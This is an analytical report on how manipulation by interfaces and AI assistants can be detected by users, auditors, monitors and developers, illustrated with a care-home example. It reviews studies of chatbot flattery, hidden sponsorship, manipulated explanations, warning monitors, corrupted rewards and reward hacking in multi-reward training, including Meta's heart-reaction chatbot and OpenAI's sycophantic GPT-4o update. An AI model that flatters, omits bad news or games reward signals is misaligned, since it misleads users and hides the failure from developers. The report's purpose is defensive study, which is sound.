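In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021), Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues showed 406 British adults ten screens based on real online services, nine of which contained dark patterns. Participants saw each screen for 10 to 40 seconds, then described anything on it that might influence their behaviour. About 59 per cent of participants spotted the dark pattern on at least five of the nine screens.

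People found some tricks much more easily than others. In the study, 84 per cent noticed warnings that a hotel was about to sell out, and 71 per cent noticed a button that shamed them for declining an offer. Fewer noticed the preselected options on two screens (40 and 38 per cent). Only 14 per cent fully identified the trick on a screen that used one button to collect several kinds of consent. Emotional pressure was therefore easier to notice than preselected options, although the study had only one or two examples of each trick.

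These people were also looking for tricks. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite an earlier study by Di Geronimo and colleagues in which most people failed to recognise dark patterns in mobile apps, but did better once they knew there might be some. According to *About Engaging and Governing Strategies* (2023), Di Geronimo's team found dark patterns in 95 per cent of the 240 apps it checked, so people who look only when warned will miss many of them.

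Noticing a trick doesn't always help people resist it. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated their likelihood of being influenced at 0.39 for the sell-out warnings, which nearly everyone had spotted, and −0.85 for the shaming button. *All in one stroke?* (2021) adds that people who recognised more of the tricks expected to be influenced less, while general awareness of manipulative design made no difference. Participants were predicting their own behaviour and may have been overconfident.

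Suspicion also depends on where people expect tricks. In *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), 49 people rated dark patterns on car displays more favourably than those on shopping sites, but most of the difference disappeared after a short tutorial. Subtler designs aroused less suspicion. Ana may similarly be on guard when she books a hotel but not when a sympathetic assistant discusses her father.

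### Noticing manipulation in conversation

In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 people compared manipulative and neutral chatbot replies in eleven scenarios. They readily noticed false claims of authority, commercial bias and intrusive questions, but often saw flattery and politeness as normal chatbot behaviour. A few preferred the manipulative replies because they found them comforting or convenient, and people are unlikely to report a tactic they enjoy.

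*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, measured how often people notice such tactics as they happen. In it, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot. Ten of its 28 replies were meant to contain a manipulative tactic, and participants could flag any reply they thought manipulative. Four fifths flagged none of the ten. Participants flagged flattery 4 per cent of the time, the chatbot's invented human memories 14 per cent, and topics it had slipped in without being asked 2 per cent.

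Participants accepted 77 per cent of the suggestions that came with flattery, a higher share than for any other tactic. This doesn't show that flattery works best, because nobody saw the same suggestions without it.

Some users notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users recognised stock praise at the start of replies. Others proposed ideas they knew were bad, checked the answers against other chatbots or books, or noticed that the chatbot reversed its position when they rephrased a question. One user deliberately suggested weak business plans for a start-up, and ChatGPT supported them all. The study includes only people who noticed something and wrote about it, so it can't show how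 many users never noticed.

Most of these methods need something to compare the chatbot's answer with. Ana could ask her assistant about a care home she already knows is bad, and she would have reason to distrust it if it praised the place. She can't check her own relief this way, because she doesn't know how worried she should be until she finds the inspection report.

### Disclosing the influence

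A common remedy is to tell people that someone is trying to influence them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Each participant chose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
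| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot that promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its purpose | 40.7% |

The warning and labels made a difference small enough to be due to chance. Disclosure also failed in the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. But in an experiment that Chandrashekar and Fillon describe, a default stopped working when people learned of the seller's possible motive.

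Only 22.3 per cent of people who talked to the openly promoting chatbot said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. When the chatbot hid its purpose, the share fell to 14.6 per cent, but the chatbot also had less influence. Compared with the search engine, open promotion had an effect of about 1.7 on the logit scale, the same as the aggressive dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. Hidden promotion had an effect of about 0.9. A system that tries to avoid detection may therefore have to give up some influence, at least in conversation.

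Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar instead of their book, both before and after revealing which books were sponsored. In each group that had talked to a chatbot that promoted books, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points after the revelation, even in the group that had seen the labels all along. Between 30 and 39 per cent had kept their book at first, so most of those people still kept it. A choice that someone keeps after full disclosure is better evidence of what they want, though here the alternative was only a dollar.

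### Choices people never made

A person might also fail to notice that a system has recorded the wrong choice. In the original experiments on *choice blindness*, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other one. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they hadn't made.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with the kind of comparison that developers use to train language models. Fifty people each chose the better of two AI answers in a series of comparisons and explained their choices. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91 per cent of the swaps. One had picked an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substituted answer as accurate, although it called Lucifer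 a planet.

Asking people to confirm their recorded preferences is therefore a weak safeguard, at least for answers that matter little to them. Ana would surely notice if the assistant booked the wrong home, but she might not notice if it misreported which of two brochures she had preferred a week earlier. People can be just as wrong about their feelings, as Valins found when men accepted false recordings as their own heartbeats.

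*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, NeurIPS 2024) showed that an AI system's explanation of its advice can steer people, even though it might seem to help them catch bad steering. Participants guessed people's incomes, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or judged whether texts were biased or toxic. An AI system gave them a recommendation and showed how much each feature of the case had supposedly counted towards it.

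The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. They then searched for explanations that would make the network predict the decision they wanted. In the reoffending task, they wanted people to expect black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. The altered explanations still had to support the AI's recommendation.

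The altered explanations made people's decisions more unfair on at least one of two measures in three of the four tasks, though the evidence was weaker for judging toxicity. Participants rated the altered explanations as just as transparent and useful as genuine ones. When the researchers used the same method to help people, accuracy rose in three tasks and the ratings again didn't change. Li and Yin infer from these ratings that people didn't notice anything wrong. They didn't ask participants directly about tampering, so a few may have had doubts that the ratings missed.

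### What an outside auditor can check

An auditor can open the same booking page from many accounts and compare what each account sees. Software can do much of this work, as in the crawl of shopping sites by Mathur and colleagues. Private conversations are harder to audit. The auditor usually has to pose as a user, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, and would miss a tactic that the model uses only on certain people. This is why standard tests missed learned manipulation in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

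Reassurance is also hard to judge from its wording. "You're doing the right thing for your father" could be kind and true, or a way to stop Ana asking about inspections. To tell which, the auditor needs to know about the homes, her father's needs and what the assistant knew when it wrote the sentence. The auditor needs much less context to judge a box ticked in advance.

But an auditor can also miss influence on choices. The adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues steered people's choices by controlling when they received rewards, so a crawler would have detected nothing unusual on the screen.

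George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 paper, propose a way to find such steering in records of behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a record of each user's choices and rewards.
2. Train a very small neural network, with four internal units, to predict the next choice from the earlier ones.
3. Work out where the network's preference would settle if the user kept choosing one option and getting no reward. This resting value is called a *fixed point*.
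4. Compare the user's fixed point with those of people in an ordinary environment, and flag users who fall outside the normal range.

In a game with two options, the fixed point was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. The change of sign means that repeated failure left people leaning towards the opposite option from usual. A similar reversal appeared in a task where people had to press a key or hold back. George and colleagues also found that people's earlier behaviour predicted how far an adversary would move them, with a correlation of −0.60. Such predictions could help an auditor protect vulnerable users or an operator find them.

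The method suits games and feeds, where people make many small choices and get quick results. It would not help in Ana's case, because she books a care home only once. It also needs a comparison group that nobody has steered, which may not exist if a site has always steered everyone. An unusual fixed point might only mean that the site attracts different customers or has changed what it sells.

### Warnings during a conversation

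Software could also detect manipulation for the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a cartoon dog that sat beside the chat and barked when a language model detected a manipulative reply. People followed 71.7 per cent of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations without the dog, and 53.7 per cent when it gave a warning they could dismiss. The share who chose an overpriced hotel with worse reviews fell from 50 to 13 per cent. When people had to type a response to each warning before continuing, they followed 63 per cent of the recommendations, which wasn't reliably lower than without the dog.

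People who got the dismissable warning didn't flag noticeably more replies themselves, so a warning can change what people do without making them better at spotting manipulation. The warning system also flagged about four of the 18 replies that weren't meant to be manipulative. The experiment measured only how people responded to manipulative advice, so it doesn't show whether these false alarms made them reject good advice too.

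An interface from October 2026 gives more detail about each tactic. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing risky decisions on someone who wanted help managing money. After the third reply, about half of them saw a warning that the chatbot might be manipulative, and from then on labels marked manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on the reader and revealed the hidden aim it served.

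People without the interface moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot promoted, while those with it moved 3.3 points. People with the interface also judged the chatbot less ethical and less reliable, but fewer than one in twenty of their messages challenged its motives.

This is a large effect, but the interface had access to the chatbot's written plan for each reply, including its tactic and aim, which it wouldn't have in real use. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. They measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.35 to 0.49 between two human readers, and 0.01 to 0.11 between a language model and those readers.

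The dog's classifier did much better, agreeing with the researchers' script about 80 per cent of the time. But its chatbot had instructions to produce obvious examples, such as describing one hotel warmly and its rival in a single plain sentence. Smith and colleagues had made their chatbot subtle because people in an early trial could spot the manipulation without help.

A monitor that reads only the conversation also can't flag the omission of an inspection report that never comes up. A monitor with access to the assistant's plans and sources might catch it, if the plan recorded the decision to leave the report out. The developer would have to provide that access.

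### What a developer can test

Developers have records that users and auditors lack, but records of choices alone may not be enough to detect tampering. Biechy and colleagues proved that a user who misjudges her own results can make exactly the same choices as an accurate user with different options. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the user is biased should still think so after a million recorded choices.

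This proof covers errors that stay the same whatever the user believes. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias, which grows stronger as the user becomes more certain. They prove that a user with this bias can stay with a worse option forever, so a long and consistent record doesn't always reflect a well-informed preference. The run of forced failures that exposes this bias can't expose a user whose only error is overlooking some successes, because she sees every failure correctly and reacts as an accurate user would.

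An assistant that leaves out bad news can put an accurate person in the same position as the biased user. If it omits the bad inspection report, Ana mistakes a poor home for a good one. Her booking then looks like a sensible choice between better homes than she really had. The developer can detect this effect by showing the report to a random half of users and comparing what the two halves book and how they feel.

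Such experiments can detect small effects on either signal. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a mood shift of half a standard deviation, a developer needs about 65 people in each group. Detecting a rise in bookings from 50 to 60 per cent takes about 390 in each group. A service with a million users could run both experiments in a day. It is harder to know what to vary and what the result means. A ticked box gives people no new information about a home, so the extra bookings it produces are suspicious. An improvement in mood might come from tampering, or from an assistant explaining good news clearly.

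The developer also needs more than the usual measures of a reward model to detect tampering. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after swapping some of the preferred and rejected answers. The standard check is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher score. Swapping the answers in 10 per cent of comparisons lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

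Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a model trained on clean labels. When half of a reward model's training labels had been swapped, its picks were no better than random. Its own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

Swaps did the most damage when Wu concentrated them on close comparisons. Real tampering would probably be concentrated there too, because a default or a little flattery mostly sways people who are nearly undecided. If the same influence also affected the comparisons used for testing, accuracy would look even better than it should.

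### Is emotional tampering harder to detect?

The main argument for this claim applies equally to feelings and choices, since nobody has a record of how Ana would have felt without the reassurance or what she would have booked without the ticked box. In both cases, the developer can only estimate the average effect by comparing groups. The cases differ in the record of the cause, because a log shows whether the box was ticked, while a transcript of kind words doesn't show whether they were justified.

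People also have less reason to complain about tampering that makes them feel better. Someone who finds an unwanted subscription on her bank statement has lost money and knows which company took it. Ana may never learn that her relief was unwarranted, and if her father does badly in the home, she may blame herself instead of the assistant.

The argument fails for crude emotional pressure. People spotted the shaming button more easily than preselected options, and in De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps, begging users to stay made them more likely to say they would leave the app. The argument also fails for subtler ways of steering choices. Almost nobody noticed that a chatbot had listed sponsored books first, although this didn't change choices much. Altered explanations and carefully timed rewards did change decisions, and they left nothing obvious for the person to find.

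The rates at which people noticed tactics also overlap.

| Tactic | Mainly targets | Share noticed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming people who decline | Feelings | 71% | Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues |
| Preselected options | Choices | 38–40% | Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues |
| One button for several kinds of consent | Choices | 14% | Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues |
| Chatbot promoting sponsored books | Choices | 22% | Salvi and colleagues |
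| Chatbot hiding that promotion | Choices | 15% | Salvi and colleagues |
| Chatbot inventing human memories | Feelings | 14% | Poonsiriwong and colleagues |
| Chatbot flattery | Feelings | 4% | Poonsiriwong and colleagues |
| Chatbot slipping in a topic | Choices | 2% | Poonsiriwong and colleagues |

These figures are comparable only within a study, because some participants searched screens for tricks, some could flag replies as they went, and others answered a question afterwards. Detection seems to depend more on how obvious a tactic is than on whether it targets feelings or choices. The claim that one kind is easier to detect is most convincing when it compares gentle reassurance with a fixed setting on a page, and when the observer is an auditor or a developer. For users, the evidence doesn't favour either kind, and the experiment by Sabour and colleagues was too small to settle the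 question.

### What European law requires regulators to show

The European Union has separate rules for manipulative interfaces and manipulative AI. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Consumer and data-protection law covers many other cases. Regulators can often start an investigation by examining the page itself.

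To enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, a regulator has to show that a system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that these seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. It also has to show that the person made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to cause the harm.

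Both rules are about decisions, so the assistant would probably break neither if it falsely reassured Ana but she booked the home she would have booked anyway. But a system learning from her mood would still have learned something false.

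## Learning from both signals at once

A system that learns from both feelings and choices could use each to check the other. If Ana sounds relieved about a care home but doesn't book it, or books it but sounds miserable, one of the signals may be misleading. This check fails if the same influence affects both signals. A second signal also gives the system another way to raise its score.

### When other evidence reveals the truth

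In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues worked out when a system can learn the true reward from readings that may be wrong. In their model, the system moves between *states*, or situations. Every state has a true reward, but in some states the system observes a false one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

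If observed rewards can be wrong in any way, no strategy is safe. For every possible world there is a mirror-image world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$, but the sensor's errors leave the observed rewards unchanged. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so a strategy that works in one fails in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a system gets than it would under the best possible policy. They prove that every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

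They therefore assume that designers have made some states safe and that at most $q$ of the others give false readings. These assumptions aren't enough for an ordinary reinforcement learner, because it learns the shower's value only while standing in it, where the sensor is broken. Even a robot that tries to maximise the true reward, and treats its readings purely as evidence of that reward, can do almost as badly as possible.

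The result changes if the robot can learn about one state while it is in another, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. It can then find the true reward if it can check each state's reward from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, true readings always outnumber false ones. For example, if at most one state gives false readings, two states that agree are enough, because at least one of them must be right. If they disagree, the robot needs a third state to tell which one is right.

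Ana's tone and her booking come from the same conversation, so they don't count as readings from two states. If the assistant has left out the bad inspection report, that omission can make both wrong. Asking her again after she has read the report would add a separate reading.

The proof also assumes that whether a reading is false depends only on the state the system is in, not on the state the reading describes. That assumption suits a broken sensor, but Everitt and colleagues say that errors caused by people's irrationality probably need different assumptions. If Ana wrongly believes that expensive homes are always better, she will take that belief into every conversation, so asking her in three different places won't remove the error.

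The paper also compares several sources of evidence. A system that infers values from a person's actions learns mainly about situations she can soon reach, so if one of them is misleading, the system may never get evidence from elsewhere to check it. In one example, the system misreads the person's actions in one state and can't tell whether she likes it there or is trying to leave. But fooling this system takes a much more elaborate set-up than fooling one that learns from rewards, so it may be less vulnerable. This slightly favours choice signals, though it concerns actions that the system misreads, whereas a ticked box changes the action itself.

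Everitt and colleagues expect systems that draw on several sources to be the safest. They point out that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. When reward is the only source available, they suggest a system that picks at random among all states with a reward reading above some threshold, rather than seeking the highest reading. If high rewards are common and no more than one state in a thousand gives a false reading, the system's average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assistant that can phrase false reassurance in endless ways may have more false readings than that.

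### How often agreement is wrong

The following calculation is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a learner is trying to work out which of two care homes suits each person better. Feelings point to the wrong home in 30 per cent of cases and choices in 20 per cent. If these errors are independent, both signals are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent of cases and both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent. They agree in the remaining total of 62 per cent, and the chance that they are wrong when they agree is

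$$\frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.56} \approx 9.7\%.$$

A learner that acts only when the signals agree makes about half as many errors per decision as one that relies on choices alone.

Now suppose that a misleading feeling also makes the choice wrong in 60 per cent of cases. Choices are still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but both signals are wrong in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 per cent of cases and both are right in 68 per cent. When they agree, they are wrong 20.9 per cent of the time, which is no better than choice alone.

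| Misleading feelings that bring the choice with them | Both wrong | Signals agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 6% | 62% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 12% | 74% | 16.2% |
| 60% | 18% | 86% | 20.9% |

With these error rates, agreement stops being useful once the share reaches about 56 per cent. A developer who didn't know about the dependence would probably conclude that agreement was still useful, because the signals agree more often as the dependence grows.

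The table also uses fixed error rates, but training could change them. Rewarding a system whenever both signals look good gives it an incentive to find ways to influence both.

### How feelings affect choices

The *affect heuristic* is a mental shortcut in which people judge something by how they feel about it instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages. It helps explain why people who consider a technology risky also tend to consider it useless, even though many risky things are very useful.

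Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, asked young Swedish adults to rate the risk and benefit of 64 activities, from vaccination to skydiving. The average risk and benefit ratings had a correlation of −0.85. The correlation was almost the same, −0.86, when one group rated only the risks and another only the benefits, so people weren't just trying to keep their two answers consistent. Within individuals, the average correlation was weaker, at −0.50. Part of the pattern may be accurate, since some activities, such as taking ecstasy, may really be high in risk and low in benefit.

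Experiments give better evidence that one judgement affects the other. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated a well-known experiment from 2000 with 1,552 people in Britain and the United States. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. They then read a text that described either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated both again. Information about one generally moved the other in the opposite direction. For example, a text about low risks also made the technology seem more beneficial. But reading about low benefits didn't change how risky people thought the technologies were.

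Efendic and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that feelings connect the two judgements, because people may infer one from the other. Either explanation causes trouble for a value learner. If the assistant makes a home seem safe by omitting its inspection report, Ana may also think better of its food and staff, even though nobody has mentioned them, and be more likely to book it.

Other experiments measured choices directly. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), people repeatedly chose between pictures that won or lost them money, and were regularly asked how they felt. In three such tasks, people preferred options that had left them feeling better, beyond what the options' payoffs explained. *Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016) likewise found that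 a model based on people's feelings about possible outcomes predicted their choices better than existing models based on value.

Feelings also predict major decisions. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used decades of surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia to predict whether people would move house, separate from a partner, change jobs or go into hospital the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single number for a person's satisfaction with that part of life predicted the event better than a set of economic and social facts, such as income, education and marital status.

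That kind of dependence is useful to a learner. If a man is unhappy in a bad job and then leaves it, his mood and his choice are related because both correctly reflect that the job is bad. The check is weaker when the errors in the two signals are related, and a survey of ordinary life doesn't show how strongly they are.

Not every feeling affects what people choose. In *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task*, how people expected an option to make them feel predicted their decisions, but how they felt at that moment did not. *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* reports that people who felt more stirred up were more cautious about risks and losses, while how pleasant their feelings were had no reliable effect. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making*, a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, finds that emotions unrelated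 to a decision can affect how people handle risk, and that the effect depends on the emotion.

A figure as high as 60 per cent is therefore more plausible when the assistant changes how Ana feels about a particular home than when it just cheers her up. Leaving out the inspection report is the worst case, because the resulting false belief changes both how she feels about the home now and how she expects to feel about it later. Choices can also influence feelings, as when someone comes to like a home more because she has booked it.

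### Three rules for combining signals

A developer with both signals could add them together, reward the system only when both are good, or treat disagreement between them as an alarm. The table, which is also this report's own, compares these rules using invented scores, out of 1, for the home with the bad report.

| What the assistant does | Relief | Booking | Sum | Both at least 0.5? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
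| Gives her the report plainly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 0 |
| Gives her the report but soothes her | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | No | 0.4 |
| Gives her the report but ticks the box | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | No | 0.4 |
| Leaves out the report | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Yes | 0 |

Adding the two scores gives every trick a higher reward than honesty. Requiring both scores to reach 0.5 removes the reward for soothing Ana and for ticking the box, but not for hiding the report. An alarm set to go off when the scores differ by 0.3 would also catch the first two tricks and miss the third. An honest assistant could still do well under all three rules by finding Ana a better home, if there is one.

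The rules differ more in practice than this suggests, because training often increases the easiest single signal first. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for the right answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the reward for right answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Once most of its attempts looked like that, training had few right answers left to reinforce.

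The problem came from adding the three rewards together. No single reward was faulty, since the researchers wanted good formatting and short answers too. The effect varied by model. After this training, average accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 56 to 38 per cent for one model but rose from 8 to 16 per cent for another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent with a five-part reward. After about 1,300 training steps, its scores for good behaviour were still rising, but its accuracy had begun to fall.

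Yuan and colleagues propose changing the weights during training so that rewards that lag behind count for more. This raised the first model's accuracy to 61 per cent because the lagging reward was the reliable one. If Ana's assistant had learned to produce relief but few bookings, the same method would put more weight on bookings and so increase the pressure to steer them.

### Meta's heart reactions

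The most informative test of adding signals involved real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot partly on heart reactions, a rating users leave by pressing on a message and selecting the emoji.

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Meta chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts were more strongly linked to people continuing to use the chatbot. People who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of messages on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 per cent. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would keep people using the chatbot.

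The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta saw when it gave those versions to users. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. Both were trained on data from paid experts who picked the better of two answers, so helpfulness was a choice signal, although the choices weren't the users' own.

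Three versions of the chatbot had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
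| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7 per cent increase is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 1 to 19 per cent. Helpfulness fell by 16 per cent in the version with the most hearts, and safety scores fell in both versions, although the paper's introduction says that the training maintained helpfulness and safety.

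The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the version with the lower weight on hearts said goodbye in reply to a greeting. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the higher weight said goodbye repeatedly.

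Companion apps that pressure people as they leave have the opposite fault, though both exploit farewells. Scoring a system on how long people stay rewards it for delaying goodbyes, while scoring it on hearts rewards it for saying goodbye sooner. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the version with the lower weight. However, "bye" had already become almost three times as common in that version, and it answered a greeting with a goodbye, the kind of reply they say resembles reward hacking.

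The helpfulness reward may not have prevented the goodbyes because each reward model had its own set of prompts. As described, the helpfulness model didn't score the replies that the heart model rewarded, so neither signal could counteract the other on the same reply.

### Making one signal a condition

Han and colleagues suggest a different rule for future training, which rewards a reply for its predicted hearts only if its helpfulness score is high. They didn't test the rule, but they expect it to let the chatbot say "bye" when a user is really leaving and to stop it from repeating the word.

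*GDPO* (2026) gives some evidence for it from other tasks. When one objective is much easier than the rest, a model often concentrates on it whatever weights the developer sets. Making the easier reward depend on the harder one improved performance on the harder objective more than increasing its weight did. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a related family of methods that maximise some objectives and treat others as limits.

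A developer who makes one signal a condition for counting the other first needs to know which is easier to influence in that particular product. A chatbot can probably produce relief more easily than a booking, so its developer might count relief only when the person also books the home. On a shopping site that can tick boxes, bookings are easier to produce, so the developer should count a booking only when the person also feels relief.

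The rule also has a drawback for people with mixed feelings. Ana may book a good home and still feel guilty for months. An assistant rewarded only when the customer both books and is happy would get no reward for helping her, and it might learn to talk her out of her guilt.

### Disagreement as an alarm

In the calculation with a 30 per cent error rate for feelings and 20 per cent for choices, feelings disagree with 14 of every 20 wrong choices if the errors are independent, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would catch most of them. If misleading feelings lead to a wrong choice 60 per cent of the time, the alarm would catch only 2 of the 20. It also can't show which signal is wrong, and some of its warnings will be about people like Ana whose feelings really are mixed.

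Researchers know this problem from *ensembles*, which are groups of reward models or AI judges whose scores developers combine. If each judge makes different mistakes, averaging cancels many of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much the average improves. For $J$ judges with equally large errors and an average correlation of $\rho$ between those errors, the group is worth

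$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J - 1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Two judges are worth two if their errors are uncorrelated and only one if their errors are identical. In the dependent version of the care-home example, a variant of this formula for unequal errors puts feelings and choices together at about 1.2 independent signals.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that comparing the judges' scores can never reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better. Finding the error takes evidence from outside the group, which is close to what Everitt and his co-authors found about safe states. But random errors in a single outside standard look just like an error shared by all the judges. Using two outside standards with unrelated errors solves this problem.

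Shared errors become more harmful as a system searches harder for a high score. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much search inflates the average score when a system generates $K$ answers and keeps the one that scores highest. This limit grows with the square root of $\log K$, so picking the best of 64 answers instead of the best of 4 raises it by 73 per cent.

AI models share many errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models. The majority was right on 84 per cent of the questions, and the best single model on 91 per cent. On 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model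 was right. Models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong answer.

These two studies tested factual answers and forecasts, not judgements of what people value. A mood reader and a booking record measure different things, so they might share fewer errors than two language models do. But both signals come from the same person, so neither can reflect an inspection report she hasn't seen.

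### An alarm that OpenAI overruled

Noticing disagreement helps only if someone acts on it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

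The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or any tests of each change's contribution, so we can't tell from its account how much of the problem came from the ratings.

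Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, which is the kind of disagreement an alarm is meant to detect. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it was weighing a few people's impressions against a large amount of data. It decided to trust the users' reaction, and later called that the wrong decision.

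Those user trials also weren't a separate check on the new reward, because both relied on what users liked at the time. A model that had learned to please users would do well in both. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

### Feedback that comes later

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Asking users later could correct some of this, because a mood that depends on a soothing tone will probably have faded by the next day.

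In terms of the corrupted-reward results, a delayed answer is useful if it comes from a state where the original influence has stopped. A delay alone doesn't ensure this. A month later, Ana may still not have seen the inspection report, or the assistant may have gradually changed what she wants.

Delayed choices have the same weakness. Han and colleagues suggest training on longer-term signals such as trust or whether people keep using the chatbot, though they found that continued use is hard to predict from individual replies. People can also come back for reasons that have little to do with how well a chatbot serves them. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week experiment, the warmer versions made people more interested in AI companionship without improving their emotional health.

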